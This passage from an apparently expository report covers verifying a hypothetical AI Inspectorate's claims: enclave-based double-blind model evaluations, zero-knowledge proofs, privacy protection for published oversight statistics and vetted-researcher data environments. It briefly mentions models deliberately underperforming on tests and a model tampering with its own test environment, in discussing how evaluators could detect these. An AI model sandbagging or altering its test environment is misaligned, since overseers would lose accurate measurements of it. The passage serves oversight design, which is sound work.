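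Both sides also have to agree beforehand on a program that restricts what can leave the enclave. A list of questions with the model's answers would reveal the test if it reached the developer. For claim D, the program needs to output only whether the score fell below the line, or at most the score itself.

The measurement covers the program but not the files it reads, so the program should also recompute the commitments to the weights, the questions and the danger line, and include them in its signed output. The laboratory can compare these with the commitments that the Inspectorate logged before the original test. If they match, the laboratory knows that the enclave used the same three files, without having seen any of them.

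The second score may differ from the first, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If each answer is independent and equally likely to be right, two honest runs of this test would differ by 15 or more about one time in twenty. The laboratory should therefore check that the model scored below 60 again, not that it scored exactly 31.

Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off. If that party saw the results first, it could start the test five times and announce only the run it liked. The Inspectorate's log could prevent this if the rules required an entry before every run and another with the outcome. An abandoned run would then show up as a first entry with no outcome.

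### When the code is secret too

Enclaves protect a customer from a cloud company. Here two customers also need protection from each other. *Double Blind Evals* explains the difference with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program, check that the enclave is running it, and each send it their balance. This works because neither minds the other reading the program.

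A developer doesn't want to reveal the code that runs its model, because that code contains trade secrets. A tester may not want to reveal its scoring method either. But if the Inspectorate can't read the developer's code, it can't check whether that code copies the test questions and sends them out.

The proposed solution hides how the code combines its steps but restricts which steps it can use. Large models consist mostly of basic operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, from public software libraries. Each side may black out parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The Inspectorate then knows that the hidden code can't send the Inspectorate's questions anywhere, although it doesn't know what the code computes.

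### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined tried a simpler version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this rehearsal, which used no real secrets, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

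Each organisation first provided a mock version of its file, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mocks, and staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. An enclave in Microsoft's cloud then received the actual files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the work. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would not be with a commercial model.

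On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a "double-blind" test with actual secrets, in which the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of its kind for a proprietary, "frontier class" model.

The participants claim this was the first evaluation of its kind, but the claim is fairly narrow. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI tests, had already helped evaluate encrypted medical imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave. The 2024 trial was also earlier, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the trial did not protect either organisation's confidential assets. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which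 was the fastest and cheapest of its family and which Google had made generally available in July 2025.

AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it separately. AVERI is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage founded it after leaving OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own secret prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

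| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of public biology data | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Main chips | AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who checked the attestation | NVIDIA's and Microsoft's services | Google's services |
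| Could reviewers read all the code? | Yes, including the model's design | No |
| Published result | Time taken | The method, with no safety score |

AVERI alone decrypted the AILuminate prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's pilot report, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small quantitative part. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI does accept credits for using models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

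The pilot did not do what claim D requires. An enclave can show which program produced the answers, but not whether people later graded them properly, and outsiders had no score to confirm. The pilot is decent evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree to a test on these terms, even though lawyers and security teams might well have prevented it.

*Double Blind Evals* says that enclaves slow the computation by less than 5 percent, which is NVIDIA's figure for its chip and was not measured in the pilot. The paper doesn't report how much money or staff time the pilot took. The main burden, as in 2024, was legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models have to be spread over many chips. Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the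 model's design.

### What stayed with Google

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied much of the software. Rewriting the model's code to use only public libraries was too much work, so reviewers could not inspect all of it or check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The syft-restrict check, which should have guaranteed that hidden code could not leak the prompts, therefore covered only part of the code.

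Google had published the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders had validated the process for building it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce one exactly. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore depended partly on Google for the evidence that Google could not read its prompts.

According to *Double Blind Evals*, a customer using an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against it. In most uses, the cloud company has little to gain from reading a customer's data. This usual argument for enclaves is weaker in the pilot, because the cloud company was also the developer under test.

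I have no reason to think that Google read the prompts, and doing so would have risked a lot for a model that old. But the Inspectorate would need a different arrangement for a model that could be suspended. It could rent the enclave from a company that isn't one of its 20 developers and check the chip makers' signatures itself. The developer would have to let its weights leave its own cloud in encrypted form. Some developers would probably refuse unless the law required it.

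Most of what is known about the pilot also comes from people who took part. *Double Blind Evals* lists both Google and OpenMined as its first author's employers, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders.

### Official interest and access to a model's internals

The American centre, then still called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says they will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, for reasons such as national security. They plan to use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both trials, and the results are meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name a developer, model or deadline, so it doesn't commit anyone to running a test.

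In July, NIST launched a programme that uses a trusted host in place of an enclave. Outside experts submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models on the datasets. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. This approach avoids most of the technical difficulties, but it only satisfies people who trust NIST, so the recursive oversight problem remains.

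Both enclave trials let the tester send questions and read answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) observes that most outside testers get no more access than this. To find out whether a model has deliberately underperformed, a tester may need to see the numbers inside it as it runs, but developers fear that the tester could use those numbers to copy the model.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tries to get around this. The model would run in an enclave with a standard interface through which testers could request certain internal signals but not the weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface. For now, the Inspectorate cannot examine a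 model's internals unless the developer grants access directly.

### Proofs in place of hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip. A developer would commit to its model's weights and then prove that a model with those weights gave certain answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) uses this method to prove how a model with secret weights scored on a public test. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), the developer also commits to its training data, so it can prove facts about how it trained the model. That paper tested its method on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than Gemini or Claude.

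Size matters because the proof has to account for every step of the computation. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights file) for each token. Suppose a fairly small model has a billion parameters and handles 500 tokens for each of the Inspectorate's 400 questions. That makes

2 × 10^9 × 500 × 400 = 4 × 10^14

operations. A modern AI chip can do this in under a minute, but proving a step takes far more work than carrying it out. If it took 10,000 times as long, a one-minute test would need about a week. The surveillance proofs of 2018 were cheap because they only compared short documents.

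The second obstacle, which faster computers won't remove, is that whoever makes the proof has to know all the inputs. The developer would see the questions if it made the proof, and the Inspectorate would need the weights to make it instead. The two could in theory compute the proof jointly by secure multiparty computation, but that would add even more work.

Proofs would be more useful after the Inspectorate has retired a test. It could then publish the questions, and the developer could prove how the model scored on them. The developer could not cheat by training on the questions, because its commitment fixed the weights before it saw the questions. The Inspectorate could not safely publish questions that are dangerous in themselves, so an enclave is still the better option for many of the tests that matter most.

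### What outsiders still take on trust

With an enclave, everyone has to trust the chip maker. It holds the keys that certify its chips, and if those keys leaked, someone could forge attestations. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so nobody else can rebuild and check them. *Double Blind Evals* notes that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against one victim. Researchers have published weaknesses in several generations of enclave hardware, so the Inspectorate would need rules about which chips it accepts and when to withdraw them.

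In the blog *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze, who works on these systems, argues that customers still have to trust whoever hosts the servers, because no system is unbreakable, especially when an attacker has physical access. On this view, the main benefit of these systems is that an honest host can't be made to hand over data secretly. That would be useful to an international inspectorate whose servers have to stand in some state's territory.

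Someone also has to review the code carefully. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that its auditors found several flaws that undermined the privacy of an enclave system for WhatsApp messages. Meta fixed them before launch. The auditors warn that any input the system fails to measure can become a weakness. Such reviews also take a lot of labor. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google system for handling private AI requests, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, and the review still excluded the AMD-based enclave platform. Independent experts may therefore have reviewed a system's code without reviewing the part in question.

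Attestation can also miss changes made after the program starts, because the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* measures software as it loads. The paper warns that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave has signed its report. It also speculates that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the enclave's hash would change and the run would stop at once. But stopping a model in the middle of a run would take repeated measurements or software that the model can't alter.

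Finally, a developer could submit a cautious version of its model for the test and sell a less cautious one. If the enclave publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the developer could also run its servers in enclaves and show users that they have loaded the same weights. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that lets users check whether they are using a model that passed its audit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly pledged to develop a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

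Even with identical weights, a product can behave differently if the developer changes its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. The Inspectorate should therefore commit to the whole configuration it tested. Because developers change these settings often, it would also have to decide which changes require a new test.

### A correct run of a poor test

Running a test correctly in an enclave doesn't make it a good test. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. It also says that experts invented the prompts and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate in normal use. When testers used prompts designed to get around the safeguards, every model did worse. Both sets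 of results could be correct, but a reader who saw only the first would overestimate the models' safety.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Repeating the Inspectorate's 400 questions would not help, because the second run would miss whatever the first run missed. A laboratory that wrote its own questions on the same subject would learn more about the model but less about whether the Inspectorate reported its score honestly.

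Secrecy makes poor tests harder to correct. When a test is public, anyone can notice a wrong answer in the key or a question that a web search could answer. With a secret test, only its writers and a few reviewers can spot these flaws, and the writers are the least likely to see their own mistakes.

The Inspectorate could disclose part of the test without spoiling the rest. It would write 800 questions, log a commitment to each, and only then draw 400 at random to disclose, using a method that it can't influence. If some questions were too dangerous to publish, reviewers with security clearance would have to read them instead. If 5 percent of all the questions were faulty, an expert who carefully checked 100 of the disclosed ones would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one fault. Because the split was random, the disclosed half would also give a fair idea of how many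 faults remain in the secret half.

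## Publishing totals, ranges and noisy counts

An outside laboratory can confirm one test score, but a parliamentary committee also wants to know how much the Inspectorate does in a year and how often it finds something wrong. Totals can show this without disclosing individual case files. The Inspectorate can count its 12 suspension orders (claim C) from its log, or the states can add up their orders without showing them to one another. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as an order. Because the body is so small, even a correct total can reveal which company received an order.

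### Deciding what to count

American intelligence agencies count similar searches in different ways. If a National Security Agency (NSA) analyst looks up one American's phone number 15 times in a store of intercepted communications, the agency counts one search term if she searches the contents of messages, but 15 searches if she searches only the records of who contacted whom. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, explains these rules. For searches of contents, the NSA also counts every term it approved, used or not, while the CIA counts only the terms its staff used.

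Similarly, if the Inspectorate suspends a training run and renews the suspension three times, it could report one order or four. ODNI counts each renewal of a surveillance court's order as a new order but does not count amendments. Either way of counting renewals is acceptable, but the Inspectorate should tell readers which one it uses and apply it consistently.

The FBI's year for counting searches runs from December to November, while the other agencies use the calendar year, so adding their figures together mixes two periods. Monthly figures would show a burst of suspensions that a yearly figure hides, but a monthly count of one is much easier to connect with a company in the news.

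Readers also need a denominator to interpret a total, and the right one depends on what they want to know. Twelve orders from 200 inspections is 6 percent. If the inspectors asked for 15 orders and the director refused three, she approved 80 percent. If 60 training runs were large enough to need supervision and each order stopped a different one, the Inspectorate suspended a fifth of them. Readers need the 200 inspections broken down by developer too, because the average is ten for each of the 20 developers, but the inspectors may have visited one developer 90 times and three others never.

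### Hiding small numbers

The 12 orders split 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 among the eight states. If State D has only one developer, its count of 1 reveals which company received the order. The risk of identification therefore depends more on how many companies could have received an order than on how many orders there were.

Statistical offices often leave small counts out of a table, which they call small-cell suppression. They also publish ranges or add random noise. Applied to the 12 orders, these methods give very different results:

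| Method | States A to H | Total | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | Everything |
| Hide counts of 1 and 2 | 5, 3, ?, ?, ?, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | One hidden state had 2 orders and the others 1 each |
| Hide all counts below 3 | 5, 3, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ? | 12 | Six states share 4 orders, in one of 90 possible ways |
| Bands of 500 | 0–499 for every state | 0–499 | Almost nothing |
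| Random noise (one possible draw) | 3, 7, 1, 2, −2, 1, 4, −1 | 15 | State B seems to have the most orders, which is wrong |

Hiding only the ones and twos gives them little protection. The visible counts add up to 8, so the three hidden counts must add up to 4. If only one count were hidden, subtraction would give it exactly. Statisticians therefore also hide some counts that aren't sensitive, or leave out the total. Hiding the zeros too would leave far more possibilities, but a committee looking for favouritism could no longer tell which states had no suspensions.

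Bands protect individual cases better, but a band of 0–499 would cover 0, 12 and 499 orders alike. The Inspectorate could suspend forty times as many training runs next year and publish the same range. Bands would also spoil the check in which the 20 developers publish their own counts and outsiders add them up. If each developer reported 0–499, the total could be anything from 0 to 9,980.

Narrower bands preserve more information. With bands of five, State A would show 5–9 orders, the other states 0–4 and the total 10–14. However, a band reveals the exact number when a count crosses its edge. If the Inspectorate updated the total after every order, everyone could tell from a change from 5–9 to 10–14 that it had just issued the tenth.

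### Subtracting one total from another

Two harmless totals can expose a company when someone subtracts one from the other. Suppose the annual report gives 12 orders for all 20 developers. In answer to a parliamentary question, the Inspectorate adds that 11 of them went to developers of language models. Nineteen developers make language models and one makes only systems for designing proteins. Anyone who knows the industry can calculate

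12 − 11 = 1,

and concludes that the protein company received an order. Statisticians call this a differencing attack. The two totals don't have to come from the same document or even the same year.

Readers can also learn about individual orders by comparing totals from different dates. If the Inspectorate reports 11 orders up to the end of September and 12 up to the end of October, it issued one in October. If only one developer stopped training that month, its competitors can guess that it received the order.

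The simplest defence is to publish a fixed set of figures on fixed dates. Before releasing anything else, the staff would have to compare it with every figure already public, including those from developers and governments. That soon becomes impractical, because nobody can foresee what others will publish.

### Adding measured noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn by subtraction, including from figures that don't exist yet. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006. The idea is to add a random amount to each count, so that the published figure would be nearly as likely if any one record were missing. For every possible published figure x,

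P(x with the order) ≤ e^ε × P(x without the order),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects more. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Someone who thought it equally likely that a particular order did or didn't exist could become at most 62 percent confident either way after seeing the figure.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise z from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

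p(z) = (ε/2) e^(−ε|z|).

Small errors are the most likely, and large ones become rapidly rarer in both directions. The chance that the published count misses the true one by more than t is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5 percent gives

t = ln 20 / ε = 3.0 / 0.5 ≈ 6.

The published figure is therefore within about 6 of the true one 95 percent of the time. For 200 inspections, that means 194 to 206, an error of at most 3 percent. For 12 suspension orders, it means 6 to 18, so readers couldn't tell whether the number had doubled since last year. The split by state would be useless, because about one time in eleven a state with no orders would appear to have more than State A, which had five.

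In the protein company's case, the Inspectorate would add separate noise to the 12 and the 11. The difference would then be 1, give or take about 8, which is too uncertain to be evidence of anything.

This calculation protects a single order. If one developer might have received three orders, hiding whether it received any requires noise three times as large. The published total could then easily be anywhere from −6 to 30. Replacing negative numbers with zero would look tidier but would raise the figures on average.

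Every additional release also weakens the protection. If the Inspectorate drew fresh noise each time someone asked for the total, a reader could ask 100 times, average the answers and usually get within 0.6 of the true figure. It should draw the noise once and repeat the same answer. The ε values of releases about the same records add up, so the Inspectorate would need a yearly limit on their sum.

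A dishonest Inspectorate could also publish 8 instead of 12 and blame the noise, which would be −4 or lower about 7 percent of the time. To prevent this, the Inspectorate could commit to the true count and a secret random number before the witnesses supply their own random numbers. The noise would depend on all the random numbers, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the Inspectorate had added it correctly.

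### The American bands

American companies that receive secret surveillance orders already report the number of orders in bands. The USA FREEDOM Act (*Public Law 114–23*, 2015), now in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, gave them four formats. Companies that use bands of 1,000 or 500 may report separate figures for court orders for the contents of messages, court orders for other data, and national security letters (FBI demands for customer records). They may do this twice a year, but the figures on court orders must be at least 180 days old. A company that combines all its orders and letters into one total may use bands of 250 without that delay. It may use bands of 100 only if the total covers a year and is at least a year old. In each format, companies may also report how many customer accounts or other identifiers the demands covered, in bands of the same width.

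The lowest range in every format starts at zero, so a company doesn't have to reveal whether it received one order or none. But the law covers only companies under a secrecy requirement, so a company that has never received an order can presumably say so, and one that reports 0–499 has probably received at least one.

In 2014 Twitter gave the government a draft report containing the exact number of national security requests it had received. The FBI objected that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued to publish them. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court applied the strictest test in American free-speech law and still ruled for the government. It accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services to avoid. The judges relied partly on classified statements that Twitter's lawyers could not read. The Supreme Court declined to hear the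 case in January 2024.

This argument is weaker for the Inspectorate. A foreign agent can switch email providers in minutes, but a developer can't easily move a training run out of all eight states, and the developer already knows about any order it received. Delay would protect most of the Inspectorate's cases while losing less information. The American law also uses delay, requiring companies that report in the two more detailed formats to wait 540 days before reporting the first order for a new service.

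### The fall in FBI searches

Even exact totals can be hard to interpret, as official American surveillance statistics show. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for an American's name or email address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but agencies may continue under a one-year authorisation that a court reportedly gave in March.

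The FBI once counted every search. For 2022 it began removing repeats, and ODNI published three years of figures both ways in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for 2022:

| Year ending 30 November | All searches for Americans | Unique search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not given | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not given | 5,518 |
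| 2025 | Not given | 7,413 |

The drop from 204,090 to 57,094 is 72 percent, but it is 52 percent when both figures are counted the same way. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, mentions the new counting method but still compares "around 200,000" with 57,094. It also describes the new figure as roughly the number of Americans searched for, but ODNI warns that one person can account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses.

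The new method also leaves out repeat searches, an omission criticised in EPIC's *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase in Section 702* (2023). An agent who looked up the same neighbour every day for a year would add only one to the total.

Much of the decline was real. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked up potential victims. That summer the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in agents' searches by default, so agents no longer searched it without realising. The end of those lookups and the new default both reduced the number of searches, but neither necessarily shows that agents had become better at following the law.

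Batch searches inflate the FBI's total of 7,413. Agents sometimes search many terms at once, and if one of 50 terms belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. In 2025 agents ran 3,486 searches in batches (not counting repeats), so a good part of the total may concern foreigners.

The count is also too low, by an unknown amount. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that agents were using a filter to find people who had been in contact with a foreign target and then reading their communications. According to Just Security, the FBI didn't treat this as searching, so it didn't count these searches, record the reasons for them or get the required approvals. The FBI switched the filter off only in early 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 totals are both incomplete. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* presents a 94 percent drop from 2022 to 2025, which uses one counting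 method throughout but omits these searches.

The violation rate has the same gap. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the government's privacy board found the FBI followed the latest search rules 98.5 percent of the time. Reviewers can calculate this rate only for searches they can examine. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the number of filter searches and the share that broke the rules both remain unknown.

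People also describe the same change very differently. When searches rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025, ODNI said they "increased slightly," while Nextgov/FCW ran the headline *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

Agencies make honest counting mistakes too. In 2022 the NSA found that it had missed 4,185 approved search terms for 2018, which raised the total published for that year from 9,707 to 13,892. The Justice Department reviewed the missing approvals and decided that they met the NSA's standard. The Inspectorate could avoid some of these mistakes by computing its totals directly from its log, but it would still miss any activity that staff didn't think they had to log, as with the FBI's filter.

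### What a good number can hide

A falling count can mean less abuse or less useful work. The privacy board thinks recent reforms have deterred unnecessary searches, but it also worries that agents have become reluctant to run proper ones. Some FBI staff described "audit fatigue" to the Justice Department's inspector general, according to Just Security. Twelve suspension orders could mean that the Inspectorate is strict, that developers have become reckless or that earlier warnings failed. If managers reward inspectors for the number of inspections they do, inspectors may make many short visits to cooperative developers.

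The IAEA's yearly conclusions are more informative because they describe what its inspectors established. From one year to the next, the number of states with the broader conclusion stayed at 75, but the number still under evaluation rose by two, which the first figure alone wouldn't show. But these conclusions depend on the agency's judgement, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

A large total can also hide one serious abuse. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a November 2026 letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, who say that agencies abused Section 702 to spy on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Nineteen thousand searches would be about 0.6 percent of the 2021 total, by either counting method, so the overall compliance rate could still be 99 percent even if all of them broke the rules.

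An increase in a published total can also mislead readers. The number of Americans whose names the NSA revealed to other agencies on request rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, readers might have thought that the NSA had changed its policy.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, to report each year how many errors came to light, how many were serious and how many of the people affected were told. An error is serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or serious harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. The separate count of serious errors is useful, but it depends on that definition and on who applies it.

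None of the AI oversight bodies described earlier appears to have published comparable yearly statistics in 2025 or 2026. The UK institute reports on individual models, and the American centre has mostly published separate assessments and agreements. These two bodies and the EU AI Office don't regularly publish figures, with fixed definitions, on models tested, dangerous results, refusals of access and their own errors. An occasional running total in an announcement wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because readers couldn't tell what it left out.

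### A reporting table for the Inspectorate

The Inspectorate should publish exact totals where they do little harm and delay figures that could identify a developer. Adding noise is worthwhile for large counts of people. A range starting at zero makes sense where confirming even one case could expose someone, such as a whistleblower. If a definition changes, the Inspectorate should publish at least two years of figures under both definitions, as ODNI did for the FBI. It should also keep corrected figures next to the originals.

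It should also count pauses that developers make after an informal request. Otherwise it could reduce its suspension orders simply by telephoning. Here is what one year's table might look like, with invented figures:

| Figure | What counts | Result | Form and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Applications to the outside court | 207 sought, 7 refused | Exact, every January |
| Inspections | One visit under one warrant | 200, at 17 of 20 developers | Exact, every January |
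| Breaches of warrant | Failed proofs and breaches found later | 3 of 200 inspections | Exact, with a short account of each |
| Suspension orders | New orders; renewals listed separately | 12 of the 15 that inspectors requested | Exact, every January |
| Informal pauses | Any pause after a request without an order | 4 | Exact, every January |
| Orders by state | The state where the developer is based | 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Cleared reviewers at once; the public after two years |
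| Secret tests | Each model's first full test | 3 of 34 models at or above the danger line | Exact, after six months |
| Staff interviewed | Each developer employee once | About 640 | Laplace noise with ε = 0.5, drawn once |
| Whistleblower reports | Each report from a developer's staff | 0–9 | Band starting at zero, every January |
| The Inspectorate's errors | All errors, whoever found them | 9, of which 1 was serious | Exact, with a full account of the serious one |

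## Admitting vetted researchers to a controlled data environment

Totals aren't enough to check claim F, because testing for even-handedness requires comparing individual cases. Statistical offices already let approved outside researchers study individual tax, school and health records in trusted research environments, which are controlled systems that release results only after they have been checked.

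### The Five Safes

In 2003 the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) received a proposal for a laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. With it came a simple scheme for discussing the risks, which had four parts. ONS added a fifth, the data themselves, a few years later. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, a 2016 working paper, set the scheme out as five questions, which in plain words are:

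| Dimension | Question | A strict control |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Experts review every proposal |
| People | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Compulsory training and accreditation |
| Settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | An isolated computer system |
| Data | Could the records themselves identify someone? | Full anonymisation |
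| Outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff check every table before it leaves |

Each dimension is a scale, and an office can be lax on one if it is strict on others. An office that puts a file on the internet can't control who uses it or why, so the anonymisation has to provide all the protection. If trained users work with the file in a locked facility, the office may only need to remove the names.

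Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, point out that the scheme usually covers two separate flows of information. Detailed records go to a few researchers, and the results later go to the public. The office that holds the data can stop either flow.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose an economist wants to know whether children who often change schools earn less as adults. The records are in the ONS Secure Research Service.

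She needs accreditation as a researcher, and can apply while ONS considers her project. She chooses datasets from a public catalogue and explains her aims and methods. According to ONS, staff check that the application is complete and feasible, and a specialist centre assesses the ethics. The Department for Education, which owns the school records, may also have to agree. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project on behalf of its Research Accreditation Panel, which reviews riskier proposals itself. The process takes about ten weeks, or longer if a data owner is slow.

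ONS then opens a project space containing the datasets she asked for, with names removed. She works in an approved location or, if the data owner allows it, through her employer's secure connection. She can't export a machine-learning model, because a trained model can retain details of the records. She needs new approval to change the project's purpose.

When she has results, she asks ONS staff to release them. Some kinds of result need less checking than others. Training slides by Safe Researcher Training (2025) separate "low review" results, such as regression coefficients (estimates of how strongly one thing goes with another), from "high review" ones, such as tables. Checkers have to look at the numbers in a table because a small count may identify one person.

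The usual minimum in the Secure Research Service is 10, which ONS chose partly because it is easy to check. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) uses that default for most pupil records but has several other rules:

| Output | Rule |
|---|---|
| Most counts of pupils, learners or teachers | No counts from 1 to 9; zero is normally allowed |
| Counts of schools of one type | Zero, or at least 3 |
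| Children in need or in care | Hide 1 to 5; round national and regional figures to the nearest 10 |
| School records linked to university records | Round all counts of people to the nearest 5 |
| Averages from records linked to university data | Hide if based on 7 people or fewer |

If the economist hides a count, she must also leave it out of the total. She can ask the department for an exception if a small count is vital to her research and she can show that it identifies nobody.

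For data on children in need or in care, the department also requires ten working days' notice before publication. Researchers also need its written consent, unless their agreement already permits them to publish. These requirements may be reasonable for protecting children, but an oversight body could use the same requirements to delay a critical paper.

### Two working environments

ONS reports that the Secure Research Service had 868 current projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months, and that researchers could apply to use 149 datasets. ADR UK, a partnership that funds research on government records, counted more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active, in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025).

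Those quarterly figures don't include breaches. In a newsletter, ONS (2022) told users that a small number of researchers had connected over their home internet without using their employer's agreed network, some perhaps deliberately. It also said it rarely punished a genuine mistake if the researcher reported it first, which is a sensible way to encourage honesty. But the newsletter doesn't give the number of breaches, so readers can't work out how common they are.

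A worse failure occurred at UK Biobank, a medical research database. Someone advertised its participants' data for sale on a Chinese website, according to Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions*. Researchers at three academic institutions had legitimately received the data. UK Biobank found no evidence of a sale and suspended the institutions' access, though suspending access doesn't recover data that has already been copied.

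OpenSAFELY, which a team at the University of Oxford runs with the English health service, keeps researchers further from the records. They write their analysis code using dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The system then runs the code on patients' records where they are stored, and the researchers see summaries. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* explains that researchers have to hide or round small counts, or combine sparse categories, before any summary leaves the system.

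OpenSAFELY publishes the researchers' code and a log of the runs, so anyone can see what a team asked, including how it defined an illness and whether it tried several definitions before settling on one. The code is safe to publish because it contains no patient data. The log also makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, since a run that never led to a paper remains visible.

### Sending questions to a company

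OpenMined built a similar system for studying the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its use at the French video platform Dailymotion, where researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion put data about its videos, and how strongly the algorithm recommended them, on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data for practice. The researchers submitted their question, their code and an explanation, and Dailymotion's staff reviewed all three before letting the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

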